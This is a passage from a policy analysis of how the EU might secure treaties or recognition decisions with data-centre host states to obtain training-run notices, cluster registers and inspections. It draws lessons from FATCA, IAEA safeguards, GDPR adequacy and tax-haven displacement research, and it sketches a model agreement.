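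Berger's account shows that the Union can move faster when it wants to, though in September the German and Emirati ministers still called for efforts to narrow the remaining gaps. The Commission is unlikely to add a hard new demand about training runs to the trade text so close to the target date. The strategic agreement looks like a better place for it, but Berger hopes that agreement will include defence and security, which would probably make it a mixed agreement. A training notice could then wait years for ratification by national parliaments, even if none of them objected to it.

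The wording of a commitment matters more than which agreement contains it. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed in 2020, has an article on AI, but it only commits them to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks, which a government can do by holding a conference. A binding development rule would state that the host "shall require" operators to report customers who use more than a set amount of computing capacity, name the authority that receives the reports, and set a date.

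Binding digital clauses have so far limited regulators more than developers. The Union's trade agreement with Japan, in force since 2019, bars each government from demanding the source code of software owned by the other side's companies, with exceptions for courts and competition authorities, among others. A similar clause in an agreement with the United Arab Emirates could hinder a safety inspector who wanted to read a developer's training code. The Union would have to write an exception for safety inspections before it asked for them.

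Putting AI in a larger agreement allows trades across subjects, such as training notices in exchange for lower tariffs on aluminium. But if the only remedy for a host's broken promise is to end the whole agreement, the Union would not use it over a missed notice, since its trade in goods with the UAE is worth about 57 billion euros a year. The AI chapter would need a smaller penalty of its own, such as the loss of one tariff cut.

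### The American bank agreements

Two sets of treaties from other fields show how bilateral agreements work out when the two sides take on different duties. The faster set is based on the American Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which requires foreign banks to tell the American tax authority about accounts that Americans hold. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it dividends, interest or similar income from American sources must withhold 30 percent of the payment.

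The law hurt many banks that could not comply because their own countries' secrecy or data protection laws forbade it, and their governments wanted a solution. In 2012 the US Treasury worked out a template agreement with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. In the more common version, banks report to their own government, which passes the data to Washington. In the other, banks report directly to Washington.

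More than 110 jurisdictions have accepted one of the two versions, including all six host states. Norway signed in 2013, Brazil in 2014, India and the UAE in 2015, Saudi Arabia in 2016 and Malaysia in 2021. The Union's members signed individually, and the Union itself is not a party.

Washington gave little in return. Some governments receive information about their own residents' American accounts, but less than they send. They learn about interest payments, for example, but not account balances. The United States promised these governments that it would work towards equal exchange, but Congress has not passed the law this would require. The United Arab Emirates has a type of agreement under which Washington sends nothing back.

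The agreements also delivered less than one would expect from how many countries signed. Some banks turned American customers away to avoid the paperwork. In 2022 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the tax authority had spent about $574 million on FATCA and had done little to use the data against people who failed to report. The AI Office could have the same problem if ten hosts sent it training notices and nobody had time to read them.

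Customer checks and training notices share a useful feature with FATCA, since operators already hold the records. But the Union has no penalty that works like FATCA's 30 percent withholding tax. It does not control a payment system that every operator needs, and it lacks the power to enforce fines on operators abroad.

The closest substitute would be a condition on access to the Union's own market. The Union could require extra evidence from developers who trained their model in a data centre that does not report, such as power records and an outside audit of their compute. Developers might then press operators, and operators might press the government, as the banks did. This would require a change to the AI Act and might break world trade rules against favouring one country over another. It would also have no effect on developers who do not want to sell in Europe, where the Union most needs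 the host's cooperation.

### The European timber agreements

The Union itself has been much slower to conclude such treaties. In 2003 it set out a plan to keep illegally cut timber off its market, and then offered a "voluntary partnership agreement" to each exporting country. The partner would build a system to trace wood from the forest to the port and issue a licence for each legal shipment. In return, licensed timber could enter Europe without the checks importers otherwise have to make.

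Nine countries signed between 2009 and 2022, but only two of them had begun to issue licences by the end of 2025. Indonesia opened talks in 2007, signed in 2013 and issued its first licences in November 2016. Ghana signed in 2009 and issued its first licences in 2025. Malaysia opened talks in 2007 but never reached an agreement.

The size of the task explains part of the difference from FATCA. A bank already has a list of its customers, while a timber partner had to agree on which of its laws counted, then build a tracking system and train people to run it. The incentive was also weaker, because a trader without a licence could still sell timber in Europe after doing the ordinary checks.

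The Union then unilaterally reduced the licence's benefit. Its 2023 deforestation law accepts the licence as proof that timber is legal, but also requires importers to show that the wood does not come from recently cleared land. For a partner that had spent years on its licensing system, the licence no longer met every import requirement.

Of the seven requests, security standards and inspections look most like the timber case, because a host would have to hire and train people before it could carry them out. Offering one late reward for all of that work would be a mistake. Ghana might have moved faster if it had received part of the benefit when the tracking system covered its first region. A host could likewise earn a first benefit for a working register.

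### Recognition in data protection

A recognition decision needs no ratification. The Union has used such decisions most in data protection. Under Article 45 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Commission can adopt an "adequacy decision" stating that another country protects personal data well enough. Companies may then send Europeans' data there without special contracts. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

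A European Commission adequacy decision can change another country's rules without a treaty. To get one, Japan wrote additional binding rules for personal data arriving from Europe. The Commission had named Japan as a priority in January 2017 and adopted the decision in January 2019. Japan recognised the Union in return on the same day.

The benefit can disappear quickly, as the American decisions show. In 2000 the Commission accepted a scheme called Safe Harbour, under which American companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where intelligence agencies could read it. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already found the scheme adequate. The case went to the Court of Justice, which annulled the Commission's decision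 in October 2015. It held that "adequate" meant protection essentially equivalent to the Union's own.

In 2016 the Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to hear complaints. In July 2020 the Court annulled the Commission's decision approving Privacy Shield too, finding that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not give Europeans a proper legal remedy. More than 5,300 companies were using the scheme, and the Court allowed no transition period. The Commission adopted a third decision three years later. The General Court, the lower of the Union's two courts, upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

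A legal challenge by one private citizen ended both schemes, although the American government had not withdrawn from either and the Commission was defending both in court. A host that changed its laws in return for recognition of its development rules could lose that recognition in the same way, though the risk would perhaps be smaller. Data protection is a fundamental right in the Union's Charter, and the Court reviews it strictly. It would be harder to show that an error in a decision about training notices breached anyone's rights.

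The Commission can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to the rules it recognised. In December 2017 it accepted Swiss stock exchanges as equivalent to European ones, but only for a year, because it wanted Switzerland to sign a broader agreement with the Union. When those talks stalled, the Commission let the recognition lapse in June 2019, although Swiss exchange rules had not become worse. Switzerland responded by banning the trade of Swiss shares on exchanges in the Union.

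### Recognition in the Union's AI and cloud laws

The AI Act contains no power to recognise another country's rules for general-purpose models. The closest provision is Article 39, which concerns high-risk AI systems that an independent testing body must check before sale, such as certain products for identifying people by their faces. It allows testing bodies in another country to do these checks if that country has an agreement with the Union and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. It covers only finished systems, so it would not let an Emirati inspector confirm that a model's training was safe.

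The second candidate is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission published in June 2026 to increase Europe's data centre capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. CADA sets four assurance levels for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Inside Global Tech explains that even Level 1 requires the provider to keep its infrastructure and customer data in the Union, and that Level 3 also requires European ownership and control.

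Article 18 makes an exception at Level 3 for companies from an "associated third country". In the proposal text published by the Council of the EU, the country must meet six conditions at once:

- It has an adequacy decision under the GDPR.
- Its laws give it no control over the provider that would conflict with the Union's rules on access to non-personal data.
- It cannot force the provider to cut or degrade a service, or to apply sanctions that have no basis in European law.
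- It does not hinder the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to cloud services from the Union.
- It gives European-controlled services equal access to its own public contracts.

If a country stops meeting the conditions, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision. Article 18 doesn't mention a notice period.

In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Propp (2026) thinks the United States could fail to meet the conditions even though it has an adequacy decision, because American sanctions can force a provider to cut off a customer. American export controls might also count as hindering the supply of technology. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India would fail the first condition because they have no adequacy decision. Brazil is closer, since the Commission drafted an adequacy decision for it in 2025.

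Meeting all six conditions would do little for a host's data centres. The exception removes the requirement of European ownership but keeps the Level 1 rule on location, so an Emirati company could serve a French ministry from machines in France but not from Abu Dhabi. The exception also depends on who controls the provider, so an American operator near Abu Dhabi would count as American, as would G42 if it becomes an American company to keep its access to chips.

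The market at stake is also small. Propp reports the Commission's estimate that fewer than 10 percent of public data contracts would fall under Level 3. The market matters more to countries with large cloud exporters. The British trade association techUK estimates in *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* that losing Level 3 and Level 4 contracts would cost Britain roughly 20 to 22 billion pounds over five years. That figure comes from a lobby group during a live negotiation and includes an estimate of lost private business.

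The law is still some way from adoption, and Parliament and the Council must agree on it as equals. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, which is not Parliament's final position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). The draft would have more private companies in sectors such as energy and health assess whether they need the higher levels. It would also have the Commission recognise countries by delegated act. techUK describes this as easier access for foreign countries, but it would also let Parliament or the Council veto a decision.

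Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that on 1 December Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, welcomed the governments' "constructive progress" on the law. Most of the law's critics are outside the Union. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records their complaint that the proposal discriminates against them.

Neither Article 39 nor Article 18 covers model training. To recognise a host's development rules, the Union would have to add a new power to the AI Act and decide what those rules should be equivalent to. Infostart reports Virkkunen as saying that, under the Act, companies may not continue to develop a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. But Article 2(8) excludes development from the Act before a model reaches the market. A Malaysian official looking for the European standard on training would find that the commissioner's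 reported statement differs from the Act's text.

Recognition would have to benefit developers or operators. The Commission could, for example, accept a recognised host's security inspections as evidence that a developer has met its duties under Article 55. The developer would avoid a second audit, the host would become a more convenient place to train models, and the Commission would get evidence from a data centre it cannot enter.

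### Easy to withdraw, hard to amend

A recognition decision gives a host little certainty. Operators will not build a reporting system that takes three years to pay for itself if they could lose the benefit after one. The Commission can set a fixed term and promise to give notice and reasons before withdrawing recognition, but it cannot prevent the Court from annulling the decision.

A treaty gives more certainty, but its numerical thresholds go out of date. Suppose negotiators set the reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed to build an equally capable model then halves each year. After three years of ratification, a training run of 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP when the talks ended. The treaty would enter into force with a threshold eight times too high. If the parties needed another three years to amend it, the new threshold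 would also be out of date.

Article 218 offers a partial solution by letting the Council, when it concludes an agreement, authorise the Commission to approve later changes made by a joint committee under the treaty. The threshold, the list of reportable chips and the form of the notice could go into an annex that the committee changes by consent. The host would then have a veto, which addresses the complaint that Brussels sets the numbers alone. But a host could use that veto to protect its operators by keeping an outdated threshold. To limit this risk, the treaty could lower the threshold automatically each year unless both sides agree to keep it.

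Treaties can also lose their effect when related laws change. The Union and Switzerland have an agreement to accept each other's product tests. When a new European law on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the Union declined to update the agreement's chapter on those devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the European market even though the treaty remained in force. An AI treaty that referred to articles of the AI Act could have the same problem after the next amendment, so it should state the host's duties in full instead of cross-referencing the Act.

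The Union can use both forms with one host. The treaty would contain lasting duties, such as the register, customer checks and training notices, and would set the minimum notice either side must give before ending a benefit. The recognition decision would contain the benefits the Union must be able to stop quickly, such as accepting the host's inspections, in case the inspectors prove dishonest. Emirati negotiators would probably want everything in the treaty. The Union should resist that for inspections, because it could otherwise have to accept reports it no longer believed until the notice period ended.

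## Hybrid arrangements

In a hybrid arrangement, all hosts accept a common text or standard, and each also has terms of its own. If the Union instead signed a separate treaty with each host, it would have to negotiate the same definitions many times, and developers could look for the host whose text had a gap. A single identical treaty would avoid this, but Norway, the UAE and Malaysia are unlikely to accept the same duties. Governments have tried at least four hybrid designs, mostly in fields other than AI.

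### One standard text, signed state by state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't using nuclear material for weapons. Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA. In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a standard text for these agreements, and about 180 states have since brought an agreement into force.

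Under the standard text, a state declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and reports changes. The Agency then negotiates a confidential attachment for each facility, which sets out what inspectors may measure and where. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and the board can report an unresolved case to the UN Security Council. A compute agreement could copy this structure, with large clusters in place of nuclear material. The confidential attachments would suit Gulf governments that do not want to publish the locations of their most valuable machines.

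The standard text had a serious weakness, because in practice inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq, which had such an agreement, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the board approved an Additional Protocol, under which states report much more and inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. But states that had signed the older text did not have to accept the new one. The six host states ended up with very different obligations:

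| Host state | Standard agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Since 1972 | Since 2000 |
| UAE | Since 2003 | Since 2010 |
| Malaysia | Since 1972 | Signed in 2005, not in force twenty years later |
| Brazil | Since 1994, jointly with Argentina | Not signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Since 2009, with most inspections suspended until the end of 2024 | Not signed by the end of 2025 |
| India | Only for facilities that India lists | Its own narrower version, since 2014 |

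Saudi Arabia kept an exemption that suspended inspections for states with very little nuclear material, even while it was building a research reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency had tightened the exemption in 2005, but it then had to ask each state with the old version to give it up. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it exempted hosts with few chips and one of them then built a very large cluster.

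Nuclear suppliers did much to spread the standard text. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to states that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The UAE accepted the Additional Protocol as part of a 2009 deal for American nuclear technology. The Union has no similar control over the supply of chips.

The Union could copy another part of the nuclear bargain, though. West Germany and Japan complained in the 1960s that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, because the nuclear-armed states would not be inspected. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the same inspectors. The Union could make a similar offer for its own data centres.

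### Partial entry into the bloc's law

The European Economic Area (EEA) began in 1994, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have to keep adding new European market laws to its agreement. The Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* describes this updating as a precondition for Norway's place in the market.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can comment on a proposed EU law and send experts, but they have no vote. After the Union adopts the law, the three states and the Union add it to the EEA agreement by consensus in the EEA Joint Committee, often with adaptations. If a national parliament has to approve the decision, its government makes a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement, which normally allows six months for approval. The EFTA Surveillance Authority then supervises the law in the three states, in place of the Commission.

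The AI Act has not completed these steps. It needs an Article 103 reservation, according to a Norwegian ministry note from December 2024 published by Europalov, a website that tracks European legislation. Norway had planned to have its own AI law in force from late summer 2026. According to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), the minister responsible said in August that she hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending partly on talks with the Union about adaptations. On 30 October the government opened a consultation on the Union's July amendments. A few days later, Teige (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that Norway was still preparing its law. Until that process ends, Norwegian companies have to follow the Act only if their AI systems are for use in the Union.

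Delays like this are common. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 European laws awaiting incorporation in April 2026. Of these, 381 were at least six months past the date by which companies in the Union had to comply. One unresolved law, on genetically modified food, dates from 2003. The committee incorporated 388 laws between November 2025 and May 2026, but the Union cannot count on a quick result.

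Incorporation would also give the Union less than it wants from Norway, because the Act would have the same gaps there as in the Union. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is marked as relevant to the EEA, but Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026) describes its effect on Norwegian data centres as uncertain. Norwegian politicians are considering licences for data centres, and a licence condition might produce training notices sooner than the EEA would.

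The EEA model would be hard to extend to the other hosts. Norway accepts laws it did not vote on because it gets access to almost the whole single market, which the Union is unlikely to offer Malaysia. Even Swiss voters rejected the EEA in 1992. The Energy Community, which has extended the Union's energy law to Ukraine, Serbia and other neighbours since 2006, covers only one sector, but most of its members want to join the Union.

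### An open convention with separate terms

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The Union, the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed it in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Norway was the only one of the six host states to take part in the negotiations. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe.

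Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later. Two parties could therefore treat the same developer very differently while both complying.

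The convention also has exceptions for national security and national defence. Another exception covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run near Abu Dhabi would probably fall under this research exception even if the UAE joined. Joining would also be difficult, because states that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it has entered into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

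The convention has no bilateral annexes, but an agreement on bank accounts has something similar. In 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed a common text on exchanging account information under a standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each government lists the partners it accepts, and two governments start exchanging data only once they have listed each other and have the necessary laws. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including all six host states, and in 2023 they exchanged data on about 134 million accounts.

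The same method could work for training notices. A data centre in Johor would fill in one form, and Malaysia would choose which governments received it. It might include the Union and Japan and leave out a government it suspected of passing secrets to competitors. But mutual consent alone would probably not be enough to get governments to join. They joined the bank agreement partly because they feared ending up on a tax blacklist, and the United States, with less to fear, stayed out.

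### A guest state's law inside the host

Estonia set up a data embassy in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty so that an attack at home could not destroy its government records. It rents space in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. These arrangements involve small, friendly governments that store their own files, so they are weak evidence that a host would accept foreign control over a commercial training site.

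Saudi Arabia has proposed something much broader. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law and invited comments until mid-May. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- **Private hub:** a foreign government uses a site in Saudi Arabia for its own data and services, under an agreement between the two states.
- **Extended hub:** a company runs the site, and the law of the foreign state applies there with that state's agreement.
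- **Virtual hub:** a provider in Saudi Arabia holds customers' content under the law of a foreign state, and Saudi authorities help to enforce orders from that state's courts.

An extended hub under European law would be most useful to the Union. Once European law imposed duties for training, the agreement could let the AI Office inspect the hub and read the operator's records. American export rules would still apply to the chips, whichever state's law governed the hub.

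As with any data embassy, a developer that disliked European rules could go elsewhere. The Saudi draft would make this easier by letting other governments sign agreements for hubs under their own law. Data embassies therefore work better as a benefit for companies that want European law than as a way to control those that do not.

### Proposals to pool compute

Some researchers propose that governments share computing power, which would give them a reason to agree on rules for its use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and chips but cannot keep up alone with the United States and China. The partnership would develop its own models, with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

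The members would share a few large facilities, fewer than one per country. They would contribute money, computing power, data or staff in return for rights to use the models. Some countries could take part only as research partners. The reason to share is cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost 20.6 billion dollars in 2028, up from 3 billion in 2025, though they warn that such figures are unreliable.

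The partnership could write development rules into its founding agreement and apply them directly to its staff. But those rules would not bind anyone else, such as an American company training a model in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan, the partnership would also try to minimize its use of computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. Malaysia, with its many foreign operators, might therefore have little to contribute even if it joined. India and Norway look like better candidates, but the plan lets the founders choose the members.

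The schedule already looks optimistic. The blueprint depends on having five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that no construction had begun.

One proposal is a "compute coalition" of democracies led by the United States. It would be a loose network without a formal organisation, in which governments could approve each other's investments faster, recognise each other's safety tests and agree on common standards for reporting incidents. Members would also get preferential access to advanced chips, with terms negotiated among allies and shared standards for data centre security.

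Chip access is a stronger incentive than anything the Union can offer, but Washington would control it. The Union would be one member among several, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues criticize regulation that reaches abroad and imposes heavy compliance burdens. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, two of the hosts with which the Union most needs an agreement, would be outside the coalition, although the proposal accepts that the United States should work with them. A loose network would also have no inspectors and no clear procedure for dealing with a member that ignored the common standards.

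### What can differ between hosts

A hybrid arrangement has to settle how much host states may vary the rules. In the University of Cambridge report *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that what AI rules do matters more than their form. They analysed 327 AI policy documents from 2015 to 2024 by ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, an economic forum of Pacific Rim economies. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked the quotations by hand.

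All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes but used different methods. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours supervised trials, while ASEAN wants companies to build in safeguards before they use a system. Turobov and colleagues conclude that governments should ask whether a partner's rules achieve the same outcome, without requiring identical laws.

Critics worry that this would split the world into incompatible systems and let companies move to the weakest one. Turobov and colleagues reply that different systems can still work together, and that regional organisations are competing to build expertise, not to deregulate. But they accept that the systems may be incompatible if each region starts from its own problems. They rely on policy documents and press releases, which can be used to show that governments have similar aims but not that their methods work equally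 well. Their main themes also have little to do with training very large models.

The argument works well for some of the Union's requests. Norway could identify large customers through its existing registration system, and Malaysia could do so through a new ministry register. If both produced a reliable name and capacity for each customer, the Union would have no reason to care which office did the work.

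Host states can use different institutions, but they need shared definitions, including the same rules for counting computation. Suppose a developer performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP of a training run in Malaysia and another 6 × 10^24 in Brazil. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold. Neither country will report the run if each counts only the operations on its own territory, but both will if they count the whole run wherever it takes place.

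Separate annexes can also defeat the purpose of the common text if they let hosts drop its main duty. The Saudi nuclear exemption and the convention's declarations on companies both partly did this. For the Union, the main duty should be to give notice of every developer's large training runs, including those of developers that do not sell in Europe. The Union would gain little from a common text without it. Some states will probably refuse to sign if this duty is compulsory, but a smaller agreement that covers developers outside the European market would be more useful than a larger one that leaves them out.

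### A model agreement

The following agreement is a hypothetical treaty between the Union and any number of hosts, with a common text and an annex for each host.

**Article 1: definitions and thresholds.** A training run includes all the computing used to train one model, across all sites and countries. Operators report a run when they or the developer expect it to exceed 10^25 FLOP. They also register any cluster above 50 million TPP, whoever made the chips. A cluster of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly three months.

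Under Article 2, every host passes a law requiring operators to register large clusters, identify the customers using them and give notice of large training runs. The host names an authority to receive the reports and shares the training notices with the other parties. The Union accepts the same duties for data centres in Europe.

**Article 3: annexes.** An annex can add duties, set a later starting date or choose a method. It cannot change the definitions, raise a threshold or remove the duty to give notice. Exemptions end after four years unless the parties renew them, so that a host cannot keep one after its circumstances have changed. Three annexes might look like this:

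| | Norway | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster register | Shared in full | Full version stays in Abu Dhabi; the Union receives totals | The ministry shares it in full |
| Training notices | From the first year | From the first year | When the data centre law takes effect |
| Inspections | Norwegian inspectors | Emirati inspectors with European observers, except at military sites | From the third year, after European training for inspectors |
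| Main benefit | The Union accepts its inspections as evidence | The same, plus faster approval of investments in Europe | Software and staff for the register, then easier data transfers |

Under Article 4, each benefit starts when the host carries out the matching duty. Recognition of a host's inspections stays in a separate decision. Tariff cuts should stay out of the agreement, because world trade rules would normally oblige the Union to give other countries the same cuts.

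Article 5 promises earlier signatories any better terms the Union grants later, which gives hosts less reason to wait for a better deal. The cost of this promise depends on its wording. Suppose four hosts each receive benefits worth 10 million euros a year for notices and a register, and the Union then offers a fifth host 30 million for the same duties plus inspections. If the promise has no conditions, the first four also get 30 million each without accepting inspections. The fifth deal would then cost the Union 30 million plus 4 × 20 million, or 110 million a year, so the Union would probably not offer it.

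The clause should therefore give an earlier signatory the better terms only if it accepts the same duties. A host that could carry out inspections for 15 million a year would accept them in return for the extra 20 million, while one whose costs were 25 million would keep its old terms. The clause would then spread inspections to hosts that had at first refused them.

The American bank agreements contain a clause of this type. Washington must tell a partner about certain better terms it has granted another government. If that government accepted the same obligations, the terms apply automatically unless the partner declines. The UAE has a weaker version in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. Washington confirmed that the terms would be no less favourable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. But if another state gets a better deal, the UAE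 has a right only to details and to talks about an amendment. This could soon matter, because the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and Saudi Arabia has sought American nuclear technology without doing so.

Emirati negotiators would therefore probably ask for the stronger version. The Union would have to publish at least a summary of each annex so that hosts know which terms they can claim. Investment deals with individual member states are harder to cover. If France offered Saudi Arabia something valuable for signing, Malaysia could not claim it from the Union.

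Under Article 6, a joint committee reviews the thresholds every two years. Changes to numbers and forms apply to every party without a new signature, and a host that objects can leave with six months' notice. New duties need each party's consent, because most governments could not let a committee create them. This consent requirement repeats part of the problem with the Additional Protocol, but the article would at least keep the thresholds up to date.

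**Article 7: accession.** Any host can join by passing the required law and proposing an annex. The committee checks the annex against Articles 1 to 3 and decides by majority. A unanimity rule, like the one in the Council of Europe's convention, would let Saudi Arabia keep out a neighbour that competes for the same customers. States without large data centres could also join to receive notices and send inspectors. Some of the more expensive duties could wait until a minimum number of hosts had signed.

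## Whom to sign first, and where the computing moves

When one host signs an agreement, hosts that have not signed can offer the same machines without the duties. If Malaysia required notice of large training runs and Thailand did not, a developer that wanted privacy could rent in Thailand. This movement of regulated activity to states that have not signed is called displacement. Each new agreement sends more customers to the remaining hosts, which gives those hosts more reason not to sign. The Union could therefore sign several bilateral deals and find that the training had moved to other states.

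Nobody has measured how much computing moves elsewhere when a host accepts AI development rules, because no host has yet accepted such rules in an agreement. The best measured parallel comes from tax, where rich countries signed agreements with tax havens one at a time and economists could track where the money went.

### Where the money went after 2009

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging tax information. All of them agreed within five days, and they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Under a treaty between France and Switzerland, French officials could ask for a named taxpayer's bank records if they already had a well-documented suspicion, but not for a list of all French customers.

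Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied the effects of the treaties using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens. The data are quarterly, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not, and controlled for lasting differences between the pairs and for events that affected all of them, such as the financial crisis.

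A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Some of those deposits belonged to companies with no reason to evade tax. If tax evaders owned about half of the money, their deposits fell by roughly 22 percent.

Most of that money seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in tax havens stayed at around 2.7 trillion dollars from 2007 to 2011. With each additional treaty a country signed, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2 percent in each haven that had no treaty with it, and did not rise in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

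The G20 also made the mistake of counting tax havens' treaties without considering which countries they were with. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped them reach the required 12 without giving up many customers. The Union could make the same mistake if it counted signatures instead of the computing power that signatories host.

The treaty study covers deposits but not shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven, they still found the fall in deposits but could no longer detect the shift. A general decline in banking in the havens that signed is an unlikely explanation for the fall, because deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not fall after a treaty.

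### A simultaneous start with gaps

Having all signatories join on the same day does not solve the problem if some havens stay out. The EU Savings Directive took effect on 1 July 2005 in all EU countries and 15 offshore centres. Switzerland and most of the other centres chose to withhold tax, initially at 15 percent, on the interest that EU residents earned there. Customers could avoid the tax by letting the bank report their income to their home tax authority, so it affected only people who were hiding money.

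*Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* (Johannesen, 2014) reports that EU residents' Swiss deposits fell by 30 to 40 percent compared with those of other foreigners over two quarters, one just before the tax began and one just after. EU residents' deposits rose in Macao and Panama, the only two havens outside the scheme for which Johannesen had data. In one statistical model they roughly quadrupled from a very low starting point, while another model gave a smaller and uncertain increase.

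Some of the money never left Switzerland. The tax applied only to accounts in a person's own name, so a customer could avoid it by buying a company in Panama and making it the owner of the account. After the directive began, Swiss deposits registered to owners in Panama rose sharply. Johannesen also looked for signs that people were bringing their money home. That would have been cheapest for residents of countries with low taxes on interest, but their Swiss deposits did not fall by more than others'.

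A developer could similarly move a training run to a host state that has not signed, or leave the run where it is and have a new subsidiary rent the machines.

### What changed once almost everyone joined

The automatic exchange of bank data that began in 2017 includes all the large offshore centres except the United States. Before the reforms, more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth went unreported, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026).

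The most detailed results come from Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks to Danish tax and wealth records. They estimate that the exchange reduced the tax Denmark loses on offshore wealth by about 70 percent. Owners brought home about 40 percent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and declared another 20 percent. A further 10 percent became visible to the tax authority, which could collect the tax through audits. The researchers expect similar effects in countries with well-funded tax authorities, and later studies of France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements.

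In Norway, people who became wealthy were much less likely to move money offshore once the exchange of financial information had begun (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026, *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*). This may be the most useful result for data centres. A developer will probably leave installed chips where they are, so displacement would show up first in where companies put their next cluster.

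Wide membership may not be the only cause of these results. The new system covered nearly all havens, but it also replaced requests about named suspects with automatic reports on everyone. Boas and colleagues blame the older treaties' weak results on both the incomplete network and the need for prior suspicion. This gives the Union a reason to ask hosts for regular notices of all large training runs instead of a right to inquire about particular ones.

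The remaining gaps still attracted money. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the new exchange reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5 percent, or about 45 billion dollars, in the short term, while deposits in the United States rose by about 55 billion. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, studied records of foreign companies that bought property in Britain and found that some offshore investors replaced financial assets with real estate, which the exchange does not cover.

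Agreements can lose much of their effect if one large host stays out. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, calculate that information exchange could cover 76 percent of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but only 44 percent if wealth held in the United States stays secret. American banks do not have to report the people behind accounts that companies own. The United States also hosts about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, and none of the agreements discussed here would bind it.

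### Can training move as easily as money?

How much AI computing moves to hosts that haven't signed depends on their spare capacity. A bank can take in almost any amount of new money in a day, but a data centre has a fixed number of chips and a fixed power supply, so new customers have to wait if others are using them.

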